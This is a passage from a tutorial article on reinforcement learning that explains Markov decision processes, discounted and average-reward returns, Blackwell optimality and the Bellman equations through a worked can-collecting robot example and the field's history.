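# Reward maximisation in reinforcement learning: value functions, policy iteration and the reward hypothesis

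## The problem: an agent, its environment and a reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. Its only measure of success is a number called the reward. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward and enters a new situation. Over time, it adjusts its choices to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's Cube and to shape the answers of chatbots.

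In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) single out two features of the subject. The learner has to discover which actions yield reward by trying them, and an action may affect the immediate reward, the next situation and, through that situation, all later rewards. An action with a low immediate reward can therefore be the right choice if it leads to higher rewards later. The agent's goal has to be expressed through the reward, and the claim that every goal can be expressed this way is called the reward hypothesis.

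### One cycle of interaction

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives the current state, a description of how things stand, and picks one of the actions available there. One step later the environment, which means everything outside the agent, returns a reward and the next state, and the cycle starts again. A step need not be a fixed stretch of clock time; it can be one whole decision, however long that takes to carry out. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of the textbook that sets up the formalism, Sutton and Barto write the resulting record as

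S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The reward for action A₀ has the index 1 because it arrives with the next state, S₁. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same reward the index 0, so reward indices in its formulas can differ by one from those in the textbook.

The chapter's running example is a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Other parts of its control system steer it and work the gripper. The learning agent makes only the high-level decisions, based only on whether the battery is high or low. At either level, the robot can search for cans or stand still and wait for people to bring them. When the battery is low, it can also drive back to its base and recharge. Sutton and Barto use letters for most of the quantities, but with numbers in their place, the whole task fits in seven lines.

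| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.5 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

Each can is worth one point. A search brings in two cans, and a spell of waiting brings in one. If the robot searches on a low battery, there is a 50% chance that the battery dies. The robot then loses three points, and somebody has to rescue it before it starts again fully charged. The discount factor γ is 0.9 here, so each further step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9.

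A short run might be: high, search, 2, low, search, −3, high, wait, 1, high. The rewards over these three cycles sum to zero.

The table also shows why the agent cannot simply choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Recharging gives no reward itself, so all its value comes from the state it leads to. Suppose the battery is low and rewards are added up without discounting. With one step to go, waiting gives a reward of 1 and recharging gives 0. With two steps to go, the robot can wait twice or recharge and then search, and either way it collects 2. With three steps to go, waiting throughout gives 3. Recharging first gives 0, then 2 from a search, then either 2 from another search if the battery is still high or 1 from waiting if it is not, for an average total of 3.5.

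### The finite Markov decision process

The table is an instance of a finite Markov decision process, or MDP. Such a process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each state, a finite set of possible rewards, and a function p that fixes how the environment responds:

p(s′, r | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′ and the reward is r, given that the agent takes action a in state s.

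For every pair of state and action these probabilities sum to 1. Adding them up over the rewards gives the transition probability p(s′ | s, a), the fourth column of the table. Weighting each reward by its probability gives the expected reward:

r(s,a) = Σ_r r Σ_s′ p(s′, r | s, a)

For four of the robot's five state–action pairs, the expected reward is the number in the last column: r(high, search) = 2, r(high, wait) = 1, r(low, wait) = 1 and r(low, recharge) = 0. For searching on a low battery, it is r(low, search) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5. If a full battery is worth having, recharging is better than searching when the battery is low, because its expected reward is 0 instead of −0.5 and it always leads to a high charge, which searching does only half the time.

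The word "Markov" refers to a condition already built into the function p, that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. If the robot's battery is low, these probabilities are the same for each action whether the battery ran down after one search or ten. If the battery aged, so that each search made the next one more likely to drain it, the labels "high" and "low" would no longer be enough to predict what happens next, but a state that also included the number of past searches would be. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future, rather than on the kinds of process one can study.

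Murphy goes further and says the assumption loses no generality, since one can always enlarge the state to include the entire past. This is mathematically correct, but full histories take a lot of time and memory to process, as Murphy also notes. No full history ever occurs twice, so an agent that treated each one as a separate state could never reuse what it had learned in any of them. The agent also often cannot see the whole state. A camera image of a door may match many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. The model for such cases is the partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer the state from what it has observed so far.

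### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state. The robot has two choices on a high battery and three on a low one, so it has six deterministic policies, among them "search on high, recharge on low" and "always wait". A random policy gives each action a probability, written π(a | s). On a low battery, for example, the robot might wait or recharge with probability 0.5 each, so its expected next reward would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A deterministic policy is the special case in which one action in each state has probability 1.

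*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) first defines a policy as a sequence of decisions, then argues that nobody needs the full sequence. A rule that gives the next decision from the current state is enough. When chance is involved, a fixed sequence may not even be possible to follow. For example, a robot that starts with a high battery cannot always carry out the plan "search, recharge, search". Half the time, its battery is still high after the first search, and recharging is not an available action in that state.

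The problem is to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, given an MDP and a discount factor.

### Rewards and labelled answers

Most machine learning uses labelled examples. In supervised learning, somebody supplies situations with the correct response to each, and the program learns to reproduce those responses and extend them to new situations. An engineer could train the can-collecting robot this way by labelling a high battery "search" and a low battery "recharge". The program would receive the right answer whatever it guessed.

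A reward carries less information than feedback that indicates the correct action. A robot that waits on a low battery and receives a reward of 1 learns how much reward waiting produced on that occasion, but not whether another action would have been better. Sutton and Barto distinguish instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action regardless of the action taken, from evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on the action taken.

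An agent with only evaluative feedback has to try actions that look inferior, because it can't otherwise discover that some of them are better. Sutton and Barto measured the effect of this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a single situation, ten actions and noisy rewards. Over 1,000 steps, a program that always took the action with the best average so far levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible of about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, it stopped trying that action after low early rewards. A program that instead acted at random on one step in ten did better in the long run and usually found the best action, but it could never choose that action more than 91% of the time, because nine tenths of its random steps went to other actions.

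A reward requires only that somebody can tell good results from bad ones, so nobody has to know the correct actions beforehand. Learning from labels requires a teacher who can give the correct action for a representative range of situations, and a new task may have no such teacher. Gerry Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program learned from the outcomes of games, and its successors eventually played better than the best human players.

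### Two traditions

Reinforcement learning combines the idea of learning from reward, which comes from psychology, with mathematics that comes from the control of machines and businesses. Research on the two was largely separate for decades.

In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the Law of Effect, which holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction followed it, and less likely if discomfort did. Alan Turing sketched a machine based on this principle in a 1948 report. When its behaviour was undetermined, the machine would choose at random and record the choice provisionally. A "pain" signal would erase the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal would make them permanent. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, containing coloured beads that stood for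 moves. After each game he added beads to the boxes used or removed beads from them. Such research then became rare. Sutton and Barto attribute this partly to confusion, since many researchers who spoke of rewards and punishments were building supervised learning systems. They give Harry Klopf most of the credit for reviving the subject in the 1970s.

The mathematical line starts with Richard Bellman, who took up multistage decision problems in 1949 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In memoirs excerpted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman says he chose the method's name because the Secretary of Defense could not bear the word "research", and "dynamic programming" sounded like something else. His book *Dynamic Programming* came out in 1957. In April of that year, *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957)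 analysed the model that now bears that name. The motivating case was a machine that wears out as it produces items. At each stage, its owner must decide whether to run it, inspect it or replace parts, and wants the lowest expected cost per item.

Ronald Howard came to the same kind of model while working on a problem for the retailer Sears, Roebuck, which, as Howard (2002) recalled, wanted to know which customers should receive its mail-order catalogues. The model had about 50 states, one transition per season, and a reward equal to the profit on a customer's purchases minus the cost of the catalogues. The best policy differed from the one with the highest immediate return, and its predicted gain of a few percent amounted to several million dollars a year. The computation was slow on vacuum-tube machines, so Howard suspected there was a more direct way to find the best policy. After six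 months of work he developed policy iteration, the subject of a 1960 book, unaware that Bellman had already published a similar idea. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) stated the discounted problem in a few lines, using an income i(s,a), transition probabilities and a discount factor, and credited Howard with solving it.

All of this assumed that the decision maker had the table, but an animal in one of Thorndike's experiments did not have one. In reinforcement learning, unlike in standard MDP theory, the environment and the rewards may be unknown to the agent (ACM, 2025). Chris Watkins brought the two lines of work fully together in 1989 with a method that learns good policies for an MDP from experience alone. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who had been working on the problem since the late 1970s, published the first edition of their textbook in 1998 and the second in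 2018. In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave them the 2024 Turing Award.

### What the formulation takes for granted about the reward

The formulation assumes that the reward function stays fixed, even though the agent does not know it. Neither the expected reward r(s,a) nor Blackwell's income i(s,a) depends on time, so a can is worth one point on the robot's first day and on its thousandth. If the office changed the value of a can, the reward function would be different, and the best policy for the old one might be a poor policy for the new one. Sutton and Barto, however, call effectively nonstationary problems the most common kind in reinforcement learning, partly because the agent's own behaviour keeps changing as it learns.

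Somebody also chose the rewards, setting the penalty for a rescue equal to the reward for three cans. The choice matters because, with no penalty, searching on a low battery would bring an average reward of 1, the same as waiting, plus an even chance of a full battery. Nothing in the MDP can show which penalty is correct. Bellman defined an optimal policy as the best one by "some preassigned criterion", and later conceded, in the memoirs that Dreyfus excerpts, that for the problems of society "we don't even know how to make our objectives reasonably precise".

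Finally, the agent cannot change the rule that assigns rewards. The robot affects which rewards it receives only by searching, waiting or recharging. For this reason, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that performs it is inside the same machine. The robot presumably carries its own can counter, but the table lists no action that would let it earn a point by tampering with that sensor.

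## Return: what exactly is added up

A return is a single number computed from a sequence of rewards. The robot's short run in the office produced rewards of 2, −3 and 1, which give a return of 0 when simply added. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return is 2 − 2.7 + 0.81 = 0.11. The choice of formula can change which policy is best.

### Totals, discounted sums and averages

Some tasks end by themselves. A game of chess finishes, and a robot in a maze finds the way out. Each such run is an episode, and its return is the plain total of the rewards up to the final step T:

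Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T

The final time step T can vary from one episode to the next. If the rewards are bounded and the average episode length is finite, the expected total reward is finite.

The can-collecting robot has no final step. If it waits forever it collects 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, and the total for a robot that keeps searching and recharging is infinite too, so plain totals can't rank the two policies. For continuing tasks like this one, the usual choice is the discounted return:

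Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If γ is below 1 and every reward is at most r_max in size, the discounted sum can't exceed r_max/(1−γ). For example, waiting forever with a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.9 gives a return of 1/(1−0.9) = 10.

The long-run average reward of a policy π also stays finite:

r(π) = lim (1/h) × E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h] as h grows without bound

The average reward per step gives a reward a thousand steps from now the same weight as an immediate one, so it suits tasks that run indefinitely and in which only the long-run rate of reward matters. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low spends two thirds of its steps on a high battery. It earns 2 on each of those steps and nothing on the others, so it averages 4/3 per step, compared with 1 for a robot that always waits.

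A task can often be formulated in more than one way. Sutton and Barto give two versions of balancing a pole on a moving cart. In the episodic version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step before the pole falls, so the return is the number of steps survived. In the continuing version, it receives −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise, and rewards are discounted by γ. A first fall at step K then contributes −γᴷ⁻¹ to the return, which is closer to zero the later the fall happens.

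### The discount factor as part of the goal

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 eight steps later. At γ = 0.9 the later reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.86, so the agent should take the 1. At γ = 0.95 it is worth 2 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 1.33, so the agent should wait. The environment and the rewards are the same in both cases, so choosing γ is part of specifying the desired behaviour, just as choosing the rewards is.

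The same thing happens in a maze where the reward is 1 for escaping and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, every escape has a return of 1, so the agent gains nothing by escaping sooner. With γ = 0.9, an escape on the tenth step has a return of 0.39 and one on the twentieth has a return of 0.14.

Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained the models on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, discounted according to the number of reasoning tokens (word fragments) used. The models' responses became substantially shorter, while their first-attempt accuracy matched that of models trained without discounting.

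This only works if γ is close enough to 1. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 90% of the time, and another takes 100 more tokens but is always right. At γ = 0.999, the extra tokens multiply the reward by about 0.905, so the longer method still has the higher expected return. At γ = 0.998, they multiply it by about 0.819, and the shorter method has the higher expected return.

### Reasons for discounting

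The usual mathematical reason for discounting is convergence. Discounting keeps infinite sums of rewards finite and makes the standard algorithms for computing values converge whatever the structure of the MDP, whereas average-reward methods often need assumptions about which states the agent can reach from which. These are good reasons to choose some γ below 1, but every such γ makes the sum finite. Convergence therefore doesn't determine which γ to use, and that choice decides whether a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 2 in eight steps.

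In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) call a discount factor "artificial" if it is part of the solution method and not the task. They ran Q-learning on a small grid-navigation task with various discount factors. Values well above about 0.83 slowed learning, and values below it led to worse policies. They also note that researchers who train agents to maximise discounted reward typically evaluate them by undiscounted totals.

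Discounting can be interpreted exactly as a chance that the task will end. Suppose the task ends with probability 1−γ after every step. The agent then receives the first reward for certain, the second with probability γ and the third with probability γ², so its expected undiscounted total equals the expected discounted return. For the robot, γ = 0.9 would mean an average working life of ten decisions, which seems far too short for an office machine. The chance of stopping also has to be the same in every state and for every action. If searching on a low battery could destroy the robot, a single γ would not capture that risk, and the designer would have to add a terminal state to the table.

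Impatience is the remaining justification. It's most convincing when the reward is money, because γ then corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or 11% at γ = 0.9. In Howard's catalogue problem, where the reward was profit, the retailer's cost of borrowing could have supplied the number. It is harder to see why a can collected at the next decision should be worth 10% less than a can collected now. (Some work on the reward hypothesis derives discounting from assumptions about preferences instead.)

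### Averaging over the states a policy visits

Sutton and Barto prove a result that at first seems to make γ irrelevant in continuing tasks. Let v_π(s) be the expected discounted return from state s under policy π, and let d_π(s) be the share of time the policy spends in s in the long run. They assume that these shares don't depend on where the agent starts. Now average the discounted returns over the states the policy visits:

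J(π) = Σ_s d_π(s) v_π(s)

A discounted return is the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. If the current state is drawn from d_π, the expected next reward is r(π). The next state is then also distributed according to d_π, because these shares are the ones that persist from step to step, so the average return from there is J(π) again. Therefore

J(π) = r(π) + γJ(π), and so J(π) = r(π)/(1−γ).

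The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by J(π) gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whether γ is 0, 0.5 or 0.99.

However, an optimal policy is normally defined as one that gives the highest return from each state separately, not the highest value of this average, and under that definition γ does matter. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and the robot always searches when its battery is high. Let H and L be its expected returns from a high and a low battery. If it recharges when low, then L = 0.5H and H = 2 + 0.5 × (H + L)/2, which gives H = 3.2 and L = 1.6. If it waits when low, its battery stays low forever, so L = 2 and H = 3.33.

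| Action on a low battery | Return from high | Return from low | Share of time on high | Return averaged over visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 3.33 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| recharge | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2/3 | 2.67 |

Waiting has the higher return from either state, but recharging has the higher average. The robot that waits ends up on a low battery permanently, so its return of 3.33 from a high battery gets no weight in the average. The robot that recharges keeps coming back to a high battery, which raises its average. A robot that has a low battery now and discounts at 0.5 compares only the return of 2 from waiting with the 1.6 from recharging. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, noting that for algorithms that pick the best-looking action in each state, changing γ changes the problem being solved.

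Their main argument is that comparing policies state by state may not identify a best one. At γ = 0.5, always waiting has a return of 2 from both states, while searching on high and recharging on low has a return of 3.2 from high and 1.6 from low, so neither policy is better from both. When every policy is available, at least one is best from all states (here, searching on high and waiting on low). But large problems require approximations that can't represent every policy. If the robot could follow only the first two policies, "optimal" would be undefined until someone decided how to weight the states.

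One option is to weight each state's value by how likely the agent is to start there. Naik and colleagues object that a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again, and they recommend the average reward instead. Sutton and Barto favour it too for continuing tasks with function approximation, where discounting also loses its guarantee of policy improvement. Neither argument counts against discounting when the task is small enough to store values in a table, or when the designer cares more about early rewards.

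### Blackwell optimality

The conflict in the robot's table disappears when γ is large enough. Recharging on a low battery gives L = 2γ/((1−γ)(1+γ/2)), while waiting gives 1/(1−γ), so recharging is better when 2γ > 1 + γ/2, or γ > 2/3. Searching on a high battery is best at every γ. So when γ is between 2/3 and 1, the best policy is to search on high and recharge on low, which is also the policy with the highest average reward.

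A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a short proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the expected discounted return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, as the formulas for the robot illustrate. The difference between two such ratios is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and states, the rankings of these policies stop changing beyond some value of γ below 1. A deterministic policy that is optimal for one discount factor between that value and 1 is therefore optimal for all of them.

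Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the average reward, but a policy that maximises the average need not be Blackwell-optimal, because rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect the average. A robot that wasted its first thousand decisions and then followed the best policy would still average 4/3. The problem is worse in episodic tasks, where every policy has an average of 0 if a finished episode counts as staying forever in a state with zero reward. Dewanto and Gallagher fix this by modelling the restart explicitly, so that one episode follows another and policies can have different averages.

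In the language-model setting, Ayoub and colleagues show that a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful responses on average. If p is the probability of a correct answer and n is the average length of a successful response, the return near γ = 1 is approximately p × (1 − (1−γ)(n−1)). The length term (1−γ)(n−1) approaches zero as γ approaches 1, so length affects the ranking only among policies with equal p.

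Choosing a γ above the threshold can be impractical. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an upper bound on the threshold for any finite MDP with rational numbers in its table, and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) tightens such bounds. But the threshold can be extremely close to 1. Earlier work cited in that paper contains problems with n states in which 1/(1−γ) has to be of the order of 2 to the power n/3, and most methods for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. A learning agent also can't compute the threshold, because it depends on transition probabilities that the agent doesn't know.

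### Learning to maximise the average

An agent can instead learn from the average reward directly. The method replaces each reward by its difference from the policy's average:

Gₜ = (Rₜ₊₁ − r(π)) + (Rₜ₊₂ − r(π)) + …

For the robot that recharges, the reward for each search is 2/3 above average and the reward for each recharge is 4/3 below. The agent isn't given the average reward r(π), so it estimates it while learning the values. Sutton and Barto used this kind of method on a queue for ten servers, where customers offer to pay 1, 2, 4 or 8 and the agent accepts or rejects the customer at the front. After two million steps, the agent's estimate of the average reward was about 2.31 per step.

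The theory for these methods is newer than the theory for discounting. Earlier convergence proofs applied mainly to problems in which every policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Even the can-collecting robot doesn't meet this condition, because if it always waits, its battery stays at its starting level, whether high or low. In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) prove convergence for a broad family of average-reward algorithms in a wider class of problems. This class includes any problem in which the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy, as the robot can by searching and recharging. They also report gaps in several earlier proofs, which they close in a companion paper.

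### Which changes to the reward leave the goal intact

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number under all three formulas, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If a can earned the robot ten points and a rescue lost it thirty, the robot should behave as before.

Changing the sizes of the rewards can change which policy has the higher return, even if the rewards stay in the same order. Suppose the penalty for a rescue were half a point instead of three. The reward for searching would still be higher than for waiting, followed by recharging and then a rescue. But at γ = 0.9, starting from a low battery, a robot that always searched would now have a return of 13.13, compared with 12.41 for one that recharged.

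Adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in a continuing task. It raises every discounted return by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ) and every average by c. With 1 subtracted from all its rewards, the robot would get 0 for waiting, 1 for a successful search, −1 for recharging and −4 for a rescue, and its best policy would not change. (Reward shaping uses additions that vary from state to state.)

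In an episodic task, adding the same constant to every reward can reverse the goal, because its total effect depends on how long the episode lasts. Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 per step until it gets out. Leaving in 10 steps has a return of −10 and leaving in 20 has a return of −20, so leaving sooner is better. If every reward is raised by 2, each step has a reward of +1. Now 20 steps are better than 10, and never leaving is best. Discounting doesn't fix this. At γ = 0.9, staying forever has a return of 10, while leaving after 10 steps has a return of only about 6.5.

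An episode that has ended is equivalent to one that continues forever with rewards of zero, and the difference arises because the constant was not added to those zeros. With discounting, adding 2 to them as well would restore the original ranking. In an episodic task, the sign of the reward per step therefore determines whether the agent gains or loses by continuing instead of finishing. If every episode had the same fixed length, the constant would add the same amount to every return and leave the ranking unchanged.

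## Value functions and the Bellman equations

A return belongs to one particular run, and chance makes two runs under the same policy differ. A value is the average over all such runs. For a policy π, the value of a state is the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows π from then on:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

The value of a state and an action together is the expected return of an agent that takes action a first, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards:

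q_π(s,a) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The state-value function is v_π, and the action-value function, or Q-function, is q_π. Each determines the other, because v_π(s) is the average of q_π(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s, and q_π(s,a) is the expected reward r(s,a) plus γ times the average of v_π over the possible next states.

### Reward and value

Rewards and values are easy to confuse because they have the same units (cans, for the robot). The environment gives a reward after each action, and the expected size of that reward doesn't depend on what the agent does later. An action's value also includes the rewards that follow, so it changes with the policy. Recharging always has a reward of 0, but its value is 9 if the robot then waits forever on a full battery and 12.41 if it searches whenever the battery is high and recharges whenever it is low.

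Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, because values are predictions of reward and the agent estimates them only to get more reward. But decisions depend on values, which are harder to obtain because the agent has to compute them or estimate them from experience, whereas the environment supplies rewards directly.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the difference between reward and value with a five-by-five grid. An agent moves north, south, east or west at random, and bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 and puts the agent on the bottom row. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and puts the agent in the middle of the grid. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because an agent on the bottom row often bumps into the edge. B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate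 reward, because from the middle of the grid the chance of reaching A or B again outweighs the expected penalty from bumps. Under the best policy, the agent walks straight back to A and receives 10 on every fifth step, so A's value rises to 10/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 24.4, although the reward for leaving A is still 10.

### The Bellman equation for a fixed policy

Computing a value from its definition would mean averaging over infinitely long runs. The recursion already used to derive J(π) avoids this:

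Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Now average both sides over everything that can happen from state s under π. The left side becomes v_π(s). On the right, the agent takes action a with probability π(a | s), which has an expected reward of r(s,a) and leads to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). Because the state is Markov, the expected return from s′ is v_π(s′) however the agent got there. The result is the Bellman equation for v_π:

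v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v_π(s′) ]

The same function v_π appears on both sides because the rewards and probabilities are the same at every step.

Take the robot that searches on a high battery and waits on a low one, again with γ = 0.9. Its two equations are

v_π(low) = 1 + 0.9 v_π(low)

v_π(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 v_π(high) + 0.5 v_π(low)]

The first equation gives v_π(low) = 10. Substituting this into the second gives 0.55 v_π(high) = 6.5, so v_π(high) = 11.82. The robot never recharges under this policy, but a high battery is still worth 1.82 more than a low one because the robot can search until the battery runs down.

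A problem with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns. In matrix form they are v = r_π + γP_π v, where r_π lists the expected reward in each state under π and P_π holds the transition probabilities. The solution is v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r_π. *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this inverse always exists when γ < 1. Multiplying a vector x by P_π only averages its entries, so their largest absolute value can't grow, and multiplying by γ then makes it smaller unless x is zero. So x − γP_π x can be zero only if x is zero, which means I − γP_π is invertible.

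One can check the answer by counting visits, a method that Grand-Clément (2026) describes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Each step is weighted by its discount, so the first counts as 1, the next as 0.9 and so on, for a total of 10. Starting from a high battery, the robot spends on average 1/0.55 = 1.82 of these weighted steps on high and the other 8.18 on low. It earns 2 for each weighted step on high and 1 for each on low, which gives a value of 2 × 1.82 + 8.18 = 11.82.

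### The Bellman optimality equation

One policy may be better in some states and another better in others, as with the robot's policies at γ = 0.5. The optimal value v*(s) is therefore defined separately for each state s, as the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from s. Similarly, q*(s,a) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking action a in s. These definitions alone don't guarantee that a single policy achieves v* in all states.

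After the first action, an agent faces the same kind of problem again from the next state, and the most it can expect from there is v*(s′). Only the first action is left to choose, which gives the Bellman optimality equation:

v*(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ]

The version for action values is

q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_a′ q*(s′,a′)

For the robot, the equation for v* becomes a pair:

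v*(high) = the larger of 2 + 0.45 v*(high) + 0.45 v*(low) and 1 + 0.9 v*(high)

v*(low) = the largest of −0.5 + 0.45 v*(high) + 0.45 v*(low), 1 + 0.9 v*(low) and 0.9 v*(high)

The maximum makes these equations non-linear, so inverting a matrix no longer solves them. But with two states, one can guess the best action in each and check the guess. Suppose searching is best on high and recharging is best on low. Then v*(low) = 0.9 v*(high), and the first equation gives v*(high) = 2/0.145 = 13.79, so v*(low) = 12.41. Given these values, every other action has a lower expected return in its state, which confirms the guess.

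| Battery | Action | Expected reward | q_π (search on high, wait on low) | q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 2 | 11.82 | 13.79 |
| high | wait | 1 | 11.64 | 13.41 |
| low | search | −0.5 | 9.32 | 11.29 |
| low | wait | 1 | 10 | 12.17 |
| low | recharge | 0 | 10.64 | 12.41 |

When the battery is low, waiting has the highest reward, but recharging has the highest value in both of the last two columns. The q_π column also shows that π is not optimal, because a robot that recharged once and then went back to following π would gain 0.64. Murphy calls this difference, q_π(s,a) − v_π(s), the advantage of the action.

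An agent that has q* can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in its current state. An agent that has only v* must also know the rewards and transition probabilities, so that it can look one step ahead and compare actions. A policy that chooses actions by this one-step comparison is greedy with respect to the value function it uses. A policy that is greedy with respect to v* maximises expected return, even though it looks only one step ahead, because v* already includes the expected rewards from later steps.

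### Why there is exactly one solution

Guessing the best actions is hopeless when there are many states. A better method comes from treating the right-hand side of the optimality equation as an operation on value functions. Let v be any list of numbers, one for each state. The Bellman operator T turns it into a new list:

(Tv)(s) = max_a [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The number (Tv)(s) is the highest expected total reward for an agent that takes one step from s and then stops, receiving v(s′) as a final reward. A list v solves the optimality equation exactly when Tv = v.

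Applying T to two lists brings them closer together. Let u and v be any two lists, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Fix a state s and an action a, and compare the expression in square brackets for u with the one for v. The reward r(s,a) is the same in both. The remaining terms differ by γ times a weighted average of the differences between u and v, which is at most γd. So for every action,

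bracket with u ≤ bracket with v + γd ≤ (Tv)(s) + γd

This bound holds for the action that makes the bracket with u largest, so (Tu)(s) ≤ (Tv)(s) + γd. Swapping u and v gives (Tv)(s) ≤ (Tu)(s) + γd. The largest difference between Tu and Tv is therefore at most γd, which makes T a contraction.

The optimality equation therefore can't have two solutions. If u and v both solved it, applying T would leave both unchanged, so their largest difference d would satisfy d ≤ γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be 0.

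A solution does exist, and repeated application of T finds it. Start from any list v₀ and let v₁ = Tv₀, v₂ = Tv₁ and so on. The change from each list to the next is at most γ times the previous change, so the changes have a finite sum and the lists settle on a limit. Applying T to that limit leaves it unchanged. If the limit is v*, as the next part of the proof shows, the error after k applications satisfies

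max_s |v_k(s) − v*(s)| ≤ γᵏ max_s |v₀(s) − v*(s)|

Starting from zero, the robot's values for high and low battery are (2, 1) after one application, (3.35, 1.90) after two and (4.36, 3.02) after three. These are the best expected discounted total rewards with one, two and three steps to go. When the battery is low, waiting gives the maximum in the first two applications, and recharging gives it from the third on. After 50 applications the values are 13.73 and 12.35, within 0.07 of the solution.

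The bound can also be used to calculate how many applications are enough for a given accuracy, without knowing v*. Every expected reward in the robot's table has absolute value at most 2, so every value has absolute value at most 2/(1−γ). Starting from zero, the error after k applications is therefore at most γᵏ × 2/(1−γ). This guarantees an error below 0.01 after 73 applications at γ = 0.9 and after 986 at γ = 0.99.

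Applying T repeatedly in this way is called value iteration. Each round has to update every state, which is easy for the robot but impossible for many games. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that the fastest computers of the time would need thousands of years to solve the game's optimality equation.

### Why one fixed policy is best from every state

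In a finite discounted MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, uses the same rule at every step and achieves the values v* from all starting states. Achieving v* therefore doesn't require a different policy for each starting state or a policy that keeps track of everything that has happened, either of which would limit the usefulness of v*. Grand-Clément calls the theorem containing this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", and its proof takes two steps.

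Let w be the unique solution of the optimality equation, and let π be a policy that takes, in each state, an action that achieves the maximum. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions. Then w also satisfies the Bellman equation for π, whose only solution is v_π, so v_π = w.

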